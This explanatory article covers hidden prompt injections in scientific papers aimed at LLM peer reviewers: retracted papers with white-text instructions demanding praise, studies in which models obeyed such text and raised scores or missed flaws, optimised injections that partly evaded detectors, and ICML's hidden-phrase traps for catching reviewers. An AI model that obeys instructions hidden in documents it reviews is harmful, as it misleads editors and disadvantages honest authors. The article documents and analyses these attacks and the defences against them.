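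In November 2026, a hidden instruction turned up in an article published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* by five authors at Northeast Forestry University in China. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, raised the matter publicly. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, confirmed that it had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026).

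The authors admitted to the publisher that they had added the instruction to a revised version of the manuscript. It was in the data-availability statement, in white one-point type, and told an AI to praise the paper, avoid criticism and recommend acceptance. The text was still there when the journal published the paper, so nobody at the journal seems to have checked the text layer.

Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes a subtler case. Nick Brown, a researcher known for finding errors and misconduct in papers, searched Google Scholar for hidden prompts and found one in a preprint, inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The prompt was an instruction to write a balanced but favourable review overall. A reviewer would be less likely to question such a review than pure praise. The journal version didn't contain the prompt.

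Nobody knows how common the practice is. Searches like Brown's find instructions that authors forgot to remove or never expected anyone to look for, and they can't cover confidential submissions. As Lin also cautions, these cases don't show that an instruction changed a decision, because the reviewers may have read the papers themselves.

### How well hidden instructions work

Hidden instructions have worked very well in experiments. For *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues surveyed scholars to derive four typical requests that a reviewer might give a chatbot. They wrote instructions for three kinds of author with different motives, some of them benign, and hid them in the PDFs of papers. They then tested the instructions with each request on several commercial systems. The instructions reliably misled the models across requests, systems and papers.

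*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed hidden instruction with one that a program improved step by step against a simulated reviewer. Both often got full marks from AI reviewers built on the leading models of the time, whereas a tuned abstract usually gains a point or two at most. A detector blocked many of the attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could partly evade it.

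In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) tested hidden instructions on 1,000 AI reviews of ICLR 2024 papers. Even very simple instructions led to acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without hidden instructions, so an author had little to gain from manipulating those models. Some 2026 models reject most papers, and an instruction that still worked on them would change far more recommendations.

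An experiment on medical papers, published in *JAMA Network Open* and summarised by Tomorrow's Publisher, found a similar result. Hidden instructions raised the quality scores that three AI systems gave in simulated reviews. In some conditions, the systems went from recommending acceptance for none of the papers to recommending it for nearly all of them. They also became worse at spotting scientific flaws, and stricter review instructions didn't consistently help.

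Whether current models still follow hidden instructions is less certain. The best recent evidence comes from ICML 2026, whose organisers tested leading models shortly before the January deadline with a harmless instruction to include certain phrases in the review. Most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The rate could be lower for dishonest instructions, because a demand for praise is easier to recognise as manipulation. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models quickly pointed out hidden text and others didn't. All of these tests predate the models available in late 2026, so an author who hides an instruction today can't be sure whether the chatbot will follow it, ignore it or report it to the reviewer.

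### Traps for reviewers

ICML tested that harmless instruction because the conference planned to use it as a trap for reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the trap worked. Of the conference's two policies, Policy A forbade any use of LLMs, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

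The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an LLM to put both in its review. There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to write the right two by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case a reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

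| Result at ICML 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Policy A reviews flagged for LLM use | 795 (about 1% of all reviews) |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews, and removed | 51 |
| Flagged reviewers whose own submissions the conference rejected | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497 (about 2% of submissions) |

Rejected papers outnumber punished reviewers because ICML requires most submissions to name one author who will review for the conference, and one person can fill that role for two papers. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not named in that role on any paper under consideration. The penalty also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

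The 795 reviews also show that hidden text works outside experiments. In each case, a reviewer gave the paper to an LLM, the LLM followed an instruction the reviewer hadn't written, and the resulting review reached the conference. An instruction hidden by an author could have affected a review in the same way.

The trap probably missed most of the forbidden use, since more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under Policy A admitted to it. The 1% figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts reviews rather than people and includes reviews under Policy B. But Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and copies the output. The trap doesn't catch reviewers who rewrite the output or give the model a screenshot.

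NeurIPS 2026 used hidden instructions too, and some reviewers objected. In *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. When reviewers asked, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask may have marked down an innocent author.

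Auer also argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of copied AI reviews. Both could be right, since authors can support a trap that careful reviewers find insulting.

The NeurIPS version may also have provided weaker evidence than ICML's. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes are stock openings that a person might well use. If every paper carried the same phrases, a single leak would have been enough for all reviewers to know what to delete, and a match would be much weaker evidence than a match with one of ICML's random pairs.

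### When authors set the trap

Authors have claimed the same purpose for their own hidden text. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, an author who had hidden a self-serving prompt says that telling the chatbot to refuse to review would have been safer but fairly useless, because the reviewer would notice and work around it. The article instead proposes a covert marker, such as an invented citation, which reveals AI use without alerting the reviewer.

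That answer badly weakens the defence offered for the July 2025 prompts. Someone who only wants to catch a reviewer using AI needs a recognisable mark in the review, and a favourable verdict doesn't help with that. Zhicheng Lin thinks a prompt that consistently asks for praise looks more like an attempt to influence the assessment.

ICML updated its reviewer instructions on 14 February 2026, promising not to penalise papers whose hidden prompts only try to detect LLM use.

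### The rules for 2026

ICLR treats a hidden request for a positive review as attempted collusion. If a reviewer's LLM follows it, the conference holds both the author and the reviewer responsible, because the author asked for a good review and the reviewer gave one. CVPR prohibits "hidden text or instructions to influence reviewers/tools" and rejects offending papers without review.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* defines prompt injection as inserting "specially crafted text" into a paper to manipulate LLMs. The conference can reject every submission by anyone listed as an author on the paper, even someone who didn't know about the injection. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn research group leaders about this in particular, since they often co-author many papers. ICML also keeps a list of people it has found to have broken its ethics rules and may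 share it with other conferences and journals.

Beyond the rules of individual venues, South Korean guidelines issued in September 2026 ban hidden prompts and restrict AI use, according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). These are probably the ethics standards for state-funded research that the science ministry announced that month. Edaily's *"AI가 쓴 연구라도 책임은 연구자"* ("Even if AI wrote the research, the researcher is responsible", 2026) reports that the ministry's standards hold researchers responsible for the final result.

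These rules cover some changes to a paper much more clearly than others. The table gives the most natural reading of the three conferences' wording.

| Change | ICLR | ICML | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden request for a good review | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hidden text that only detects AI use | Not addressed | Not penalised | Forbidden if it counts as influencing a tool |
| Visible wording tuned to an AI reviewer's scores | Allowed if accurate and disclosed | Unclear | Outside the rule on hidden text |

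ICML's definition, read literally, could include a tuned abstract. It doesn't require the text to be hidden, and an author who searches hundreds of versions for the one an AI reviewer scores highest has specially crafted the text. But "prompt injection" normally means adding instructions, and an honest abstract contains none. ICML also allows authors to write with LLMs. An author accused over visible prose alone would have a strong defence.

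The rule is even harder to enforce because it depends on intention. ICML runs prompt-injection detectors on submissions, but Yang and colleagues found that such a detector caught none of their restyled answers. Proof of intent would probably have to come from a co-author or from records of the search.

ICLR requires disclosure instead, which may reach further. Authors must state how they used LLMs, both in the paper and on the submission form, even if they only improved the wording. ICLR later announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. An author who ran a search like Kaneko's, with about 2,000 AI reviews of one abstract, would therefore have to describe it or break the rule. Writing only "We used an LLM to polish the text" would be true but would omit the search, which few authors would want human reviewers to read about.

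Older rules cover false claims. ICLR forbids misleading claims and misrepresented results, and ICML forbids knowingly inaccurate statements. An invented experiment, like the one in Baumann and colleagues' test of AI-guided revision, breaks both rules. It is harder to judge whether a bolder description of real results breaks them, and bolder framing seems to influence AI reviewers most.

Conference rules also cover rewriting for reviewer matching unevenly. ICML bans explicit or tacit collusion and misrepresenting one's publication history, so an agreement to edit an abstract and trim a publication archive would be hard to defend. A lone author who adds keywords to avoid a hostile reviewer breaks at most ICML's general ban on interfering with peer review. CVPR's rule would cover hidden keywords, because matching software is a tool, but not visible ones.

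The conferences also differ in how much AI reviewing they allow. CVPR forbids reviewers to put any part of a submission into an LLM and may bar offenders from submitting for two years. A tuned abstract can therefore work at CVPR only if a reviewer breaks the rules. An inflated review mainly harms honest authors whose papers compete for acceptance, though some commentators call hidden prompts self-defence because they affect only reviewers who break the rules.

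### Where editing ends

Conferences encourage authors to improve their papers with AI. ICML's experiment with Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before the deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 responses to a survey of authors. Of the respondents whose papers contained experiments, 31% had run new ones because of the feedback, and 35.4% of those with theoretical work had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Overall, 87.3% of respondents thought their papers had become clearer. People who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer, but these are the changes a conference would want.

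Even this tool encourages authors to write partly for the reviewer. Its announcement advised them to treat a suggestion they disagreed with as a criticism a reviewer might raise, and to consider adding a justification that would answer it in advance. The justification may supply a missing argument or only make a weakness sound less serious.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming, using the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The teacher sees only the marks. All three actions raise the marks, but only studying teaches the student anything, so Kleinberg and Raghavan call studying improvement and the other two gaming.

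In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among activities. If xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j, the evaluator sees features such as

Fᵢ = fᵢ(αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢₙxₙ),

where αᵢⱼ is how strongly activity j affects feature i, and fᵢ rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The evaluator combines the features into a score that never falls when a feature rises. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no such score can make people choose an activity if they could get features at least as good with less effort spent elsewhere. When some reasonable scoring rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the features can do it too.

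Suppose an AI reviewer rates soundness and presentation. An hour spent checking the experiments raises soundness by 0.1 points and doesn't change presentation, while an hour spent tuning the abstract raises soundness by 0.2 and presentation by 0.1. Tuning raises both ratings more per hour, so an author who cares only about the score will tune the abstract, however the conference weights the two ratings.

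Suppose a third rating comes from rerunning the paper's code, and an hour of checking raises it by 0.5 while tuning doesn't affect it. If the first two ratings have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of w, an hour of checking adds 0.1 + 0.5w to the total score and an hour of tuning adds 0.3. Checking adds more once w is above 0.4, so the conference can change what authors do without having to prove what anyone intended.

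People disagree about which activities count as improvement, and the model can't be used to resolve that. One argument for tolerating tuned abstracts is that clear writing is part of the work and helps every later reader. Researchers have also always written with reviewers in mind. A ban on "writing for the AI" could fall hardest on authors who write in a second language and depend on LLMs to polish their prose. And if a grader gives different scores to two equally good descriptions of the same experiment, the conference that chose the grader is at least partly to blame.

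The case against tuning a paper's wording to a grader is strongest when only the grader judges the wording. An author who keeps version 173 because it scored highest learns nothing else about the paper, such as what a colleague or the Paper Assistant Tool might have found unclear. If places are limited, that author may also displace someone who spent the same time on research. Once everyone tunes, the advantage largely disappears, but authors keep tuning because those who stop will fall behind.

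A fair test for an edit is whether the author would make it if only people were going to read the paper. Fixing a confusing sentence passes, and so does moving the main finding to the front, even if that also raises an AI reviewer's score. Choosing between two equally clear sentences by their AI scores fails, although the harm from one such choice is small and no one could detect it. This test separates acceptable edits from unacceptable ones better than a ban on hidden text does, but it works only as advice to honest authors. For other authors, conferences can require disclosure, punish false claims and give more weight to evidence that rewording can't change.
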